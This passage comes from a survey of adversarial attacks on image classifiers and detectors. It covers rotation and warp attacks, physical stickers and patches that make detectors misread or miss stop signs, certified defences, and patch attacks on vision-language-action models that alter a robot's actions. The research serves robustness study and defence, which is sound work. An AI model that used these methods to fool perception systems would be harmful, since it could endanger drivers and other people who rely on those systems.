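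The workshop paper reported even lower accuracy on MNIST, where the grid search left a normally trained network at 0.01%. Its grid was finer, with steps of 1 pixel and 100 angles, or 4,900 images, but its network was also different. That network scored only 81.9% on random transformations, compared with 94.2% for the later network in the full paper, and a finer grid cannot explain that difference. The later network averages its features over the whole image before it chooses a label. According to *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), such averaging makes networks much more robust to shifts, though not to rotations.

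### Why gradients do poorly

Mądry and colleagues had found that the peaks in loss inside a norm ball were nearly equal in height, so an attacker could use whichever one the search reached. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images against the angle of rotation and the size of the shift, and found many separate peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search almost no direction.

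The angles that fool a network do not form one continuous range. The network may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again. A search that starts at a random angle and follows increasing loss will often stop at a local maximum that does not fool the network, between two that do.

Engstrom and colleagues suspect that having so few settings makes this worse. With only three, a search stuck on a low peak has few directions to escape, whereas a search over thousands of pixel values has many. Their conjecture fits the contrast between the two kinds of search.

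Interpolation causes a further complication close to the original image. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, show that the interpolated value has a kink at each point of the pixel grid. If a pixel has the value x_p and the sampling point moves by t pixels along a row, with |t| below 1, the value changes by

$$t\,\frac{x_{p+1}-x_{p-1}}{2}+|t|\,\frac{x_{p+1}-2x_p+x_{p-1}}{2}$$

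Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The middle pixel becomes darker whichever way the sampling point moves, because both neighbours are darker, but the first term alone predicts that it will become brighter when the point moves to the right.

Because of the kinks, the effects of a rotation and a shift on the network's scores also do not simply add up. Bounja and Sakat tried to predict whether a small transformation would change a network's label, using 256 photographs and 16,384 transformed versions. Their predictions were wrong in 11.97% of cases when they added the separate effects and in 10.23% when they modelled them jointly, a modest difference. Engstrom and colleagues also started their gradient search from random settings rather than from the unmoved image, where every sampling point sits exactly on the grid and all the kinks coincide. So the kinks probably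 explain little of the search's failure, and the many low peaks explain more.

### Training on the worst of ten

The obvious defence is to randomly rotate and shift the training images. Engstrom and colleagues found that this nearly solved the problem on MNIST but hardly helped against the grid attack on ImageNet.

Adversarial training would normally do better, but it needs a good search for the worst case at every training step. Gradient search was too weak, and grid search would have made training hundreds of times slower. The rough approximation used instead was to draw 10 random transformations of each training picture and train on the one with the highest loss. Because the network learns from only one of the ten, training takes about six times as long as usual.

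Their other defence requires no change to training. It classifies several randomly transformed copies of the input image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. This works because a network that fails at one angle is usually right at most nearby angles.

The next table shows accuracy under the grid attack. All the defended networks in it practised on the attacker's own range of transformations.

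| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Random transformations in training | 96% | 59% | 33% |
| Random transformations in training, plus voting | 95% | 70% | 44% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97% | 69% | 53% |
| Worst-of-10 training, plus voting | 97% | 77% | 56% |

Engstrom and colleagues summarise their ImageNet result as 56% for their best model against 34% for a network trained with ordinary random transformations. The second network was trained on a wider range of transformations, with rotations up to 40 degrees, and did not use voting. With voting, it scores 47%. Worst-of-10 training therefore accounts for about 9 points of the difference when both networks use voting, and for 19 points when neither does.

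Unlike most defences against small pixel changes, worst-of-10 training barely reduced accuracy on unchanged images. The ImageNet network kept a clean accuracy of 76.1%, while random transformations in training reduced it to 66.0%. On CIFAR10 the defended network lost 1.3 points. Voting alone helped little. It raised the undefended CIFAR10 network's accuracy under attack only to 7.9%, and it lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4% because that network makes many mistakes on the rotated copies.

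### Networks that resist small pixel changes

Engstrom and colleagues also attacked networks adversarially trained to resist L∞ changes. On CIFAR10, the grid search reduced the accuracy of such a network to 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for a normally trained one. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network did worse than the normally trained one, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%. Most of this difference came from shifts. A grid of shifts alone left the L∞-trained network with 34.1% accuracy and the normally trained one with 89.8%, while rotations alone affected both about equally.

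The workshop experiments targeted the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. For every test digit, the finer grid search found a rotation and shift that fooled the network. This is strong evidence that L∞ robustness can leave a network defenceless against other harmless-looking changes, at least for these two datasets. Engstrom and colleagues did not test an L∞-trained ImageNet network.

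An attacker can also combine L∞ changes with rotations and shifts. In the workshop version, a small L∞ attack lowered the accuracy of the L∞-trained MNIST network by 2.1 points, and random rotations and shifts lowered it by about 20. Together they lowered it by 40 points, which Engstrom and colleagues called disproportionate. Transformations alone did little harm to networks trained on random transformations, but combining them with L∞ changes of up to 0.05 caused errors on another 20% of the test digits.

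The full paper covers three datasets and describes the combined effect as roughly additive. The two versions differ on whether the attacks reinforce each other, but in both, combining the attacks does more damage than using either one alone.

Defending against L∞ perturbations combined with rotations and shifts was harder than attacking with them. When the workshop team added L∞ adversarial training to random rotations and shifts, the MNIST network failed to learn a useful classifier even at ε = 0.1, a third of the usual limit.

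### A separate displacement for each pixel

A rotation moves the whole picture rigidly. The stAdv method, introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), instead gives every pixel its own small displacement, so the picture bends like a rubber sheet.

For each pixel i of the new image, the attack chooses a displacement (Δu, Δv) that leads to a source point (u, v) in the original. Researchers call the full set of displacements a flow field. The source point usually falls between pixels, so the new value again comes from bilinear interpolation:

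$$\hat{x}^{(i)}=\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(u,v)}x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u-u^{(q)}|\big)\big(1-|v-v^{(q)}|\big)$$

Here 𝒩(u, v) contains the four pixels around the source point. If the source point lies a quarter of the way from one pixel to its right-hand neighbour, the new value is 75% of the first pixel's value plus 25% of the second's. The formula lets the attacker compute how a small change in any displacement affects the network's scores.

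A free choice of displacements could scramble the picture. To prevent this, Xiao and colleagues chose the flow field w that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\;L_{adv}(x,w)+\lambda\,L_{flow}(w)$$

The first term measures how far the target label's score lies below the highest score of any other label, and reaches zero when the target label wins. The second measures the roughness of the flow, by comparing each pixel p with its neighbours q:

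$$L_{flow}(w)=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)}\sqrt{\big(\Delta u^{(p)}-\Delta u^{(q)}\big)^2+\big(\Delta v^{(p)}-\Delta v^{(q)}\big)^2}$$

The weight λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The second term depends only on differences between neighbours, so it penalises stretching, squeezing and bending but not a uniform shift of the whole picture. Larger distortions incur a larger penalty, but the attack has no fixed limit comparable to ε.

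Against undefended networks, stAdv produced the attacker's target label for at least 99.95% of MNIST images and 98.8% of CIFAR10 images. The largest displacements tended to lie along the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, even though the picture contained other things. Different flows over the same area made the network classify the image as "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat".

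Adversarial training reduced stAdv's success rate but did not stop the attack. On networks trained with PGD, Xiao and colleagues compared stAdv with the fast gradient sign method and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, both restricted to the L∞ budget used in training.

| Network trained with PGD | Fast gradient sign | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks | 2–9% | 1–3% | 28–50% |
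| CIFAR10, smaller network | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR10, larger network | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

The comparison favors stAdv, since only the competing attacks had a fixed budget. Those attacks also look weak, because PGD had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 network by over 40 points, far more than the two pixel attacks did here. Part of that difference may arise because the attacks here aimed for a chosen label, which is harder than causing any error. The result still shows that L∞ training leaves networks vulnerable to warps, which agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations.

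Blurring was a weaker defence against warps than against pixel changes. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the right label for about 80% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images, but only about half of the warped CIFAR10 images. Xiao and colleagues then treated the blur as part of the network and repeated their attack, which succeeded nearly every time.

The human study used adversarially warped versions of 600 ImageNet-style photographs. Participants saw a warped picture and its original side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. The 93 participants gave 2,740 answers and chose the warped picture in 47.0% of them, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the difference.

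This supports the claim that a warp can look natural. But the study did not include pictures from pixel attacks, so it cannot show that warps look more natural than those. It used photographs warped to fool an undefended network, and the researchers tuned λ for these photographs to find the smallest distortion that worked. Nobody rated the digits and thumbnails that fooled the adversarially trained networks, and those images may have needed stronger warps.

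Several later attacks build on stAdv, including three listed in *STBA* (2024). One combines warps with pixel changes to make a single perturbation that fools a network on over 90% of images. Another warps an image after converting it to a different colour format, and the third warps a generative model's internal representation of the image.

### The shortest path to an error

According to Engstrom and colleagues, Fawzi and Frossard were the first to show that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR10. Their 2015 method looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label, without setting limits in advance.

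This requires a way to compare a rotation with a shift or an enlargement. Pixel distance is a poor choice. If an object moves just far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, the L2 distance is the same as if it had moved across the picture and turned upside down. Fawzi and Frossard therefore imagined the picture changing gradually, added up the small pixel changes along the way, and took the shortest such path. If d(e, t) is the length of that path from the untransformed picture to the result of transformation t, their invariance score for a classifier f and a picture x is

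$$\Delta(x;f)=\min_{t}\frac{d(e,t)}{\|x\|_2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_t)\neq f(x)$$

A higher score means that the classifier tolerates larger transformations. Two classifiers with similar accuracy could have quite different scores. Training on transformed pictures also greatly affected the scores. On handwritten digits, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) trained this way was more invariant than neural networks trained without transformed pictures.

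The Manitest algorithm searches outward from the original picture over a grid of transformations until it reaches one that changes the label. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool, which replaces the grid with gradient steps. At each step, ManiFool computes which change to the pixels would bring the picture closer to a different label, keeps only the part that a slight rotation, shift or scaling could produce, and applies the corresponding transformation.

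On 1,000 MNIST digits, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image to search over shifts, rotations and scalings together, while Manitest took 29.5 seconds. ManiFool's transformations were on average 1% to 9% longer than Manitest's, depending on which types of transformation it could use.

The speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to test large ImageNet networks. Within each family of designs, deeper networks tolerated larger transformations, but this did not always hold across families, since the 18-layer ResNet was less invariant than the 16-layer VGG. They also trained a CIFAR10 network for one more pass on transformations that ManiFool found, which raised its score from 1.13 to 1.78. Random transformations of similar size raised it to 1.55. The full five passes of fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

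Engstrom and colleagues doubted that a gradient method could come close to the true worst case, because their own gradient search had done badly. ManiFool came within 9% of Manitest's grid result on average, which partly answers this doubt. But Kanbak and colleagues made that comparison on MNIST with a small network, and did not repeat it on ImageNet. Their algorithm also has an easier starting point, because it looks for the error nearest the original picture and begins there. Engstrom and colleagues began at random settings and needed to find any error in the whole range.

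The two groups agree about training. In both studies, practising on bad cases protected a network better than practising on random ones.

### An attack or a failure to generalise

A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, and most training photographs are roughly upright, so these networks may have failed on tilted pictures simply because they had never seen any. Much of the evidence supports this. A single random transformation, without any search for a bad angle, lowered the ordinary CIFAR10 network's accuracy by 32 points. After training on random rotations and shifts, the network scored 90.9% on transformed pictures, slightly more than on unchanged ones.

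But ordinary failure to generalise does not explain all of the errors. The same network's average performance had recovered, yet in the worst case it still failed: the grid search found an error on 41% of the test pictures, using only transformations within the range used in its training.

Any attacker with 775 attempts has an advantage, as with the test-set attack. Even so, the network classified 59% of the pictures correctly under every transformation in the grid. If its 9% error rate on random transformations were spread evenly and independently, practically every picture would have been misclassified at least once. The errors therefore cluster on certain pictures, which a defender could in principle find in advance by running the same search.

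Under the broad definition of an adversarial example, a tilted photograph is an attack if someone chose the angle to cause an error, but not if the camera slipped. Engstrom and colleagues emphasise the accidental cases. Objects in real scenes are seldom perfectly centred, so they argue that this weakness should concern even people who expect no attacker. A camera that films an object while moving past it will also record it from many angles without anyone choosing them.

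In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, rotations are content-preserving changes, because the attacker starts from a given picture and may alter it visibly. The worst-of-10 attack also suits the real attackers described earlier, who seldom use gradients. It is difficult to decide how much change to allow, and Engstrom and colleagues set their limits by their own judgement of similarity. A limit of 30 degrees is easier to understand than an L∞ budget of 8/255, but choosing it still requires judgement.

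### Certificates and tests in 2025 and 2026

A grid search can miss an error between two of its angles. A certificate rules out such errors by proving that the network gives the right label at every angle in a range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues describe a recent method, Super-DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026). They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, so they are concerned with normal operation rather than an attacker.

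The method follows each pixel's value as the picture rotates and encloses the curve between two straight lines. If g(θ) is the rotated picture, then for every angle in a short interval

$$\underline{A}\,\theta+\underline{B}\;\leq\;g(\theta)\;\leq\;\overline{A}\,\theta+\overline{B}$$

To find the lower line, the program computes the picture at a few sample angles and fits a line beneath those values. The true curve could still dip below the line between samples, so the program calculates how fast the value can change with the angle and lowers the line enough to stay below the curve. It constructs the upper line the same way.

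A second program then checks whether the network gives the correct label to every picture that fits between the lines. If so, the network is certainly right at every angle in the interval. If the check fails, the network may still be robust, because the space between the lines also contains pictures that no rotation can produce. Shorter intervals leave less room for these extra pictures, so the check certifies more inputs.

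On 100 test images per dataset, Cohen and colleagues' method, Super-DeepG, certified 98% for MNIST at rotations of up to 30 degrees, 65% for CIFAR10 at up to 10 degrees, and 18% for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at up to 5 degrees. The MNIST network's clean accuracy was also 98%, so every correctly labelled digit was certified. The CIFAR10 network's clean accuracy was 74%. The earlier method, DeepG, certified the same share of the CIFAR10 images but took about 2,390 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, while Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds on a graphics processor.

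These ranges are narrow compared with those in the 2017 attack by Engstrom and colleagues. The CIFAR10 certificate covers a third of the angles that attack allowed and no shifts, although the mathematics extends to combined movements. Certificates also exist for scaling, shearing and small translations, each tested separately. Cohen and colleagues excluded randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, because its guarantees are not deterministic.

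Uncertified networks still lose accuracy on rotated pictures. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, every network's accuracy fell steadily as the angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a model that misclassified a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker, and corrects the error with training that keeps the model's attention on the same parts of the object. Another approach adds a component to the network that straightens the picture first. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) reports that this improves robustness to rotation and scaling, and applies the method to photographs of moths and medical images.

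Exact rotation invariance is possible for some other kinds of data, such as three-dimensional point clouds, which represent an object as a set of coordinates. Rotating a point cloud involves no interpolation because it has no pixel grid. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) found no detectable change in the internal representations of two networks designed to be rotation-invariant, RIConv and RIConv++, when the object turned about its vertical axis.

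## Adversarial patches and other visible objects

An attacker in the physical world can usually change only what is in front of the camera, such as a road sign or their own face, and not the image that reaches the classifier. The printer, the lighting and the camera then distort that change. Very small changes often don't survive this, so in 2016 and 2017 several groups tried visible changes confined to a single object. The most extreme version is the adversarial patch, a visible image region that an attacker optimises to control a model's output and then places in a scene.

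### Eyeglass frames, a turtle and a stop sign

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured how hard it is to preserve small pixel changes in print. When the attacker could edit every pixel of a digital photograph of a face, changes averaging 1.7 on the 0–255 scale fooled a face-recognition network every time. But printing and scanning a change introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the size of the change. Three of the group later wrote the 2018 critique of Lp norms.

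They therefore confined the change to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there vary freely. To impersonate a person c, the attacker looks for the pattern r that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in X}L\big(f(x+r),c\big)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)$$

X is a set of photographs of the attacker, so the first term favours a pattern that works in many poses. The second penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not record, and the third penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ set the weight of these penalties. The formula does not limit the distance from the original face.

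Three of the researchers wore printed frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Each avoided recognition in at least 80% of the photographs, although one needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Of six attempts to impersonate a randomly chosen person, four succeeded in at least 87% of the photographs and two in about 16%. All three stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows, so the success rates may not hold for a street camera.

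Expectation over transformation deals with changing views more generally. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, first posted in 2017, optimised an attack for its average success over a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes in lighting and camera noise:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(\hat y\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

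Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants. Each step of the search draws some random transformations, uses them to estimate how changing x' would affect the average, and adjusts x'. The second term keeps x' close to the original x by comparing the two after the transformation, in a colour space where distance roughly matches how different the colours look to people. For a solid object, x' is the colour pattern on the surface, and t computes how the object looks from a random viewpoint.

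An ImageNet network labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82% of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and gave the right label in only 2%. It labelled a 3D-printed baseball "espresso" in 59% of photographs and gave the right label in only 10%. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger change to work across a wider range of transformations, which makes it harder to hide.

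Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked road signs in a similar way in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, cited by Gilmer and colleagues under Evtimov's name). They averaged over real photographs of a sign as well as simulated changes, because a simulation can miss physical effects. They altered only the sign and made the alteration resemble graffiti, which they expected people to ignore.

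A network trained on US signs classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the positions and misclassified it in 87.5% of the frames from the car.

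### The dispute over moving cameras

Before these results appeared in full, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that physical attacks would hardly matter to self-driving cars. As a car approaches a sign, its camera captures the sign from many distances and angles, and an altered sign might fool the car's software at only a few of them. The controller could ignore the occasional error by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

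They tested this with YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels several objects in a scene. They printed 100 photographs of stop signs, along with versions altered much more than usual by three standard attacks, then photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the share of photographs in which YOLO found the stop sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
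| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign attack | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated fast gradient sign steps | 29% | 27% |
| The 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved detection from close up and had no visible effect from further away, but YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so detection could not fall much further. Distance did not always weaken the attacks. In a parallel test on a traffic-sign classifier, the fast gradient sign attack reduced recognition from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. When they drove towards printed signs with a camera on the windscreen, the altered signs rarely caused errors.

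These attacks had been optimised for only one view, and Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build one that worked under most viewing conditions. OpenAI replied with a picture of a cat that a classifier misclassified at many scales and orientations. The turtle and the stickers were further evidence that such attacks exist, at least against classifiers.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues responded in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a classifier is the wrong target. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it, and close cropping removes much of the effect of distance and angle. But a detector has to find the sign itself, and it places its boxes imprecisely, so the adversarial pattern keeps appearing in a different part of the box. Lu and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster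 R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Eykholt and colleagues later tried random crops that kept most of the sign in view. Their two classifiers then gave the attacker's chosen label less often, 70% and 60% of the time on average, but they misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time. So careful cropping explains only part of the attack's success. The detector test was also a hard one for the attack, because the group had designed the stickers for small classifiers, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

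Attacks designed for detectors soon followed, the first from the sceptics. In December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical objects that fooled detectors, but only with large changes. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) used expectation over transformation against Faster R-CNN. In indoor photographs from many distances and angles, the detector labelled one of the paper's printed stop signs "person" 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues had first tried to keep the sign recognisable with an L2 penalty, but an attack strong enough to work made the sign hard for people to read, so they changed only the red area and left the white lettering alone.

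Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, caused an object detector to miss stop signs. Their attack lowered the highest stop-sign score that YOLO gave to any box until no box reached the detection threshold. They also replaced the Lp penalty of their earlier attack with one that favoured smooth patterns. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

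| Attack and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster over the sign, YOLO | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers on the sign, YOLO | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO, tested on Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

A majority vote over all the outdoor frames would have missed the sign under both attacks on YOLO. But the averages do not show in which frames YOLO missed the sign, and a car that acts on a few clear detections near the sign would still stop. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles as an open question. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame makes attacks harder but does not prevent carefully made ones.

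Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the attacks available in mid-2017 but too optimistic about later ones. The successful attacks on detectors used changes that anyone could see. This supports studying visible attacks, even if removing a stop sign would be an easier way to make a car miss it.

### One patch for many scenes

The frames and the stickers both had to suit a particular face or sign. In December 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped this requirement. The five researchers worked at Google, and two of them, Brown and Gilmer, were lead authors of the 2018 papers that criticised the standard rules and proposed a contest without them. Their patch p̂ solves

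$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operator A rotates and rescales the patch according to t, then pastes it into the image x at location l, replacing the pixels there. L is the distribution of locations, and ŷ is again the attacker's target label. The formula extends expectation over transformation to random backgrounds and positions. A pattern that relies on one particular background scores badly on the others, so the search tends to find patterns that work almost anywhere.

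Brown and colleagues also suggested that such patterns exist because a patch can be more salient to a network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn to pick out the most salient object. They predicted that a detector, which labels objects separately, would label the patch as a toaster and still recognise everything else.

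They tested patches aimed at the label "toaster" on five ImageNet networks, pasting them at random positions into 400 test images for each patch size. In the white-box tests, they optimised a patch for one network or for all five together and tested it on the same ones. In the black-box test, they optimised it on four and tested it on the fifth. All of these patches worked far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster pasted in the same way. According to *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), one of these white-box patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and a disguised one about 35%. At these sizes, some randomly placed patches must have hidden much of the object whose label they were meant to override.

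For the physical demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, one of the five networks, classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the printed patch on the table, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view. They also tried the patch on a commercial image-recognition app without access to its model, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They presented the attack as one that needs no knowledge of the classifier, but this test suggests that the patch must be much larger without that knowledge.

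This attacker differs from the standard one mainly because patches can be shared. One skilled person could design a patch and post it online, and anyone with a printer could use it. Brown and colleagues argued that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who did notice the patch might take it for art.

### Smaller patches away from the object

Karmon and colleagues worked on a similar attack at the same time but were more interested in networks' blind spots than in physical attacks. Their patches covered only 2% of the image (a 42×42 square in a 299×299 picture) and were near the corners to avoid the main object. This makes the correct label less open to dispute than with a large patch at a random position.

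They first made each patch for a single image and position. In roughly three quarters of cases, the network returned the target label with at least 90% confidence, but moving the patch by one pixel restored the original label. They then optimised patches over many images and positions, much as Brown and colleagues had done, and tested 14 of them on 100 new images. They ran this experiment both with no limits on the values inside the patch and with only valid pixel values.

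| Values inside the patch | Any wrong label | Target label | Target label with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Valid pixel values | 78.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |

Only the second row describes pictures that could exist. Success also depended heavily on the target class. "Baseball" worked on almost every kind of image, while "volcano" worked on hardly any, perhaps because a small square can hold the texture of a baseball but not the overall shape of a volcano.

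Karmon and colleagues disputed the salience explanation, that the patch simply captures all the network's attention. They used gradients to find which pixels would have to change for the network to return to the original label. Much of the required change lay outside the patch, and in some images the patch was hardly involved. This counts against the salience explanation but does not refute it, because a gradient shows where a further small change would have the most effect, which may not be where the error came from.

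### Whether a patch is only another norm

A digital patch fits easily into the language of norms. Karmon and colleagues write the altered image as

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta$$

where δ is the content of the patch, the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies matching values. Nothing outside the mask changes, so this is an L0 change in which each altered value may move across its full range. The 42×42 square contains 5,292 colour values and can reach an L2 distance of 72.7. Shifting every value in the same image by 8/255 gives only 16.2. On this description, the patch attacker has merely exchanged a small L∞ budget for an L0 budget.

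But most of the changes in that L0 ball are not patches. A 42×42 square has 66,564 possible positions in a 299×299 image, while the number of ways to choose 1,764 pixels from anywhere in the image has more than 3,700 digits. A patch attacker who can pick the best position for each image is therefore far more restricted than an L0 attacker. Brown and colleagues' attacker is even more restricted, because the same patch has to work on every image and in any position. An L0 budget cannot express this requirement because it limits the change to each image separately.

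The L0 description doesn't fit a patch that is a printed sticker. Two photographs of the same table, one with the sticker and one without, will differ slightly at almost every pixel because of noise, shadows and small camera movements, so their L0 distance is close to the maximum even if the sticker is tiny. The sticker also covers more pixels when the camera is closer, so a limit on pixels doesn't correspond to any fixed sticker size. A limit on the sticker's size in centimetres would come closer to describing what the attacker can do.

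Measuring a change with a norm also requires an original image. An attacker who alters a stop sign starts with an object but not a photograph. Someone who leaves a sticker on a table starts with neither, since the sticker has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. Imagining each picture without the sticker would give a starting point for measuring distance, but it would not limit the attacker. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a more general case, in which a dotted sticker on the camera interferes with recognition while the objects in the scene remain untouched.

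Brown and colleagues required their disguised patches to stay within an L∞ distance of a chosen design. This norm constrains how the patch looks, but not how much it changes the scene.

The digital patch is still a bounded change to a given image, and it fits the adversarial training formula of Mądry and colleagues if the set of allowed perturbations 𝒮 contains all patches of a given size. The patched image no longer has to look like the original, but an evaluator can still copy the original label as long as the object remains visible. Even then the label can be doubtful, because Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their patches contained fur, eyes or other features of the target class, like a miniature version of it. The physical sticker departs further from the norm framework because it has no original image and no fixed size in pixels.

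### Defences and newer targets

The small number of possible patch positions helps the defender. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that works with any image classifier. It uses a set of blank masks, chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. The defence classifies a copy of the image under each mask and returns the label if all the copies get the same one. If they don't, it adds a second mask to each copy whose label differs from the majority, and accepts that label only if it stays the same under every second mask.

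This gives a proof for any image that the network labels correctly under every pair of masks. One mask covers the whole patch, whatever it contains, and the network then labels the image correctly wherever the second mask falls. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains, such a certificate covers any patch content in any permitted region, including attacks not yet invented. It does not cover a patch larger than the defender planned for. Computing the certificate also requires the true label, so it can be used to evaluate a defence but not to decide whether to trust a particular answer from a deployed system. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, for inputs that may already contain a patch.

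PatchCleanser requires the network to classify partly hidden pictures. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested the defence on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. Training the networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image takes 666 runs of the network, which matches the number of single masks and pairs in a set of 36.

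Against actual patches, the retrained networks with the defence scored 80.9% and 85.7%, compared with 76.1% and 76.6% for the normally trained networks without it. The attacker had designed these patches for undefended networks, so only the certified figures hold for an attacker who adapts to the defence. All the patches were digital. The proof covers a printed sticker only if it fits within the permitted region in the camera's image.

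Defences without certificates try to find and remove the patch or train the network to withstand it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared such defences against attackers who knew how each one worked. The attackers easily bypassed SAC, while PAD remained robust. Local gradients smoothing looks for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it by making the patch smoother. *IPG* (2025) calls a comprehensive defence against patches "an elusive goal".

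Patch attacks have also spread to models that combine images with language. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the model's final answer, and claims that nobody had yet investigated patch attacks on such models. That claim is too broad, or holds only for a narrow class of models, because *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) had already defined a patch attack on models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into an action. The attack replaces the pixels in one region of the image, as in LaVAN, but a successful patch changes what a robot does rather than how a photograph is labeled.

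## Semantic changes and images made by generative models

A semantic attack changes a meaningful attribute of an existing image, such as an object's colour or pose, without changing what the object is. A generative attack produces images with a neural network, and these may have no original. Both can go far outside any norm ball, but they differ in how an evaluator knows the correct label. After a semantic attack, the original label usually still applies, since a frog recoloured purple is still a frog. A generated image has only the label that the attacker requested from the generator, so somebody has to check that the image shows that class.

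### Colour shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, changed only an image's colours. They started from a finding in psychology called shape bias, which is that people name objects by shape more than by colour. If classifiers did the same, recolouring an object would not fool them. The attacker's task is to find an image x* with

$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x)\quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*)\neq F(x)$$

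where Ω stands for human vision and F for the classifier. Nothing here limits the size of the change.

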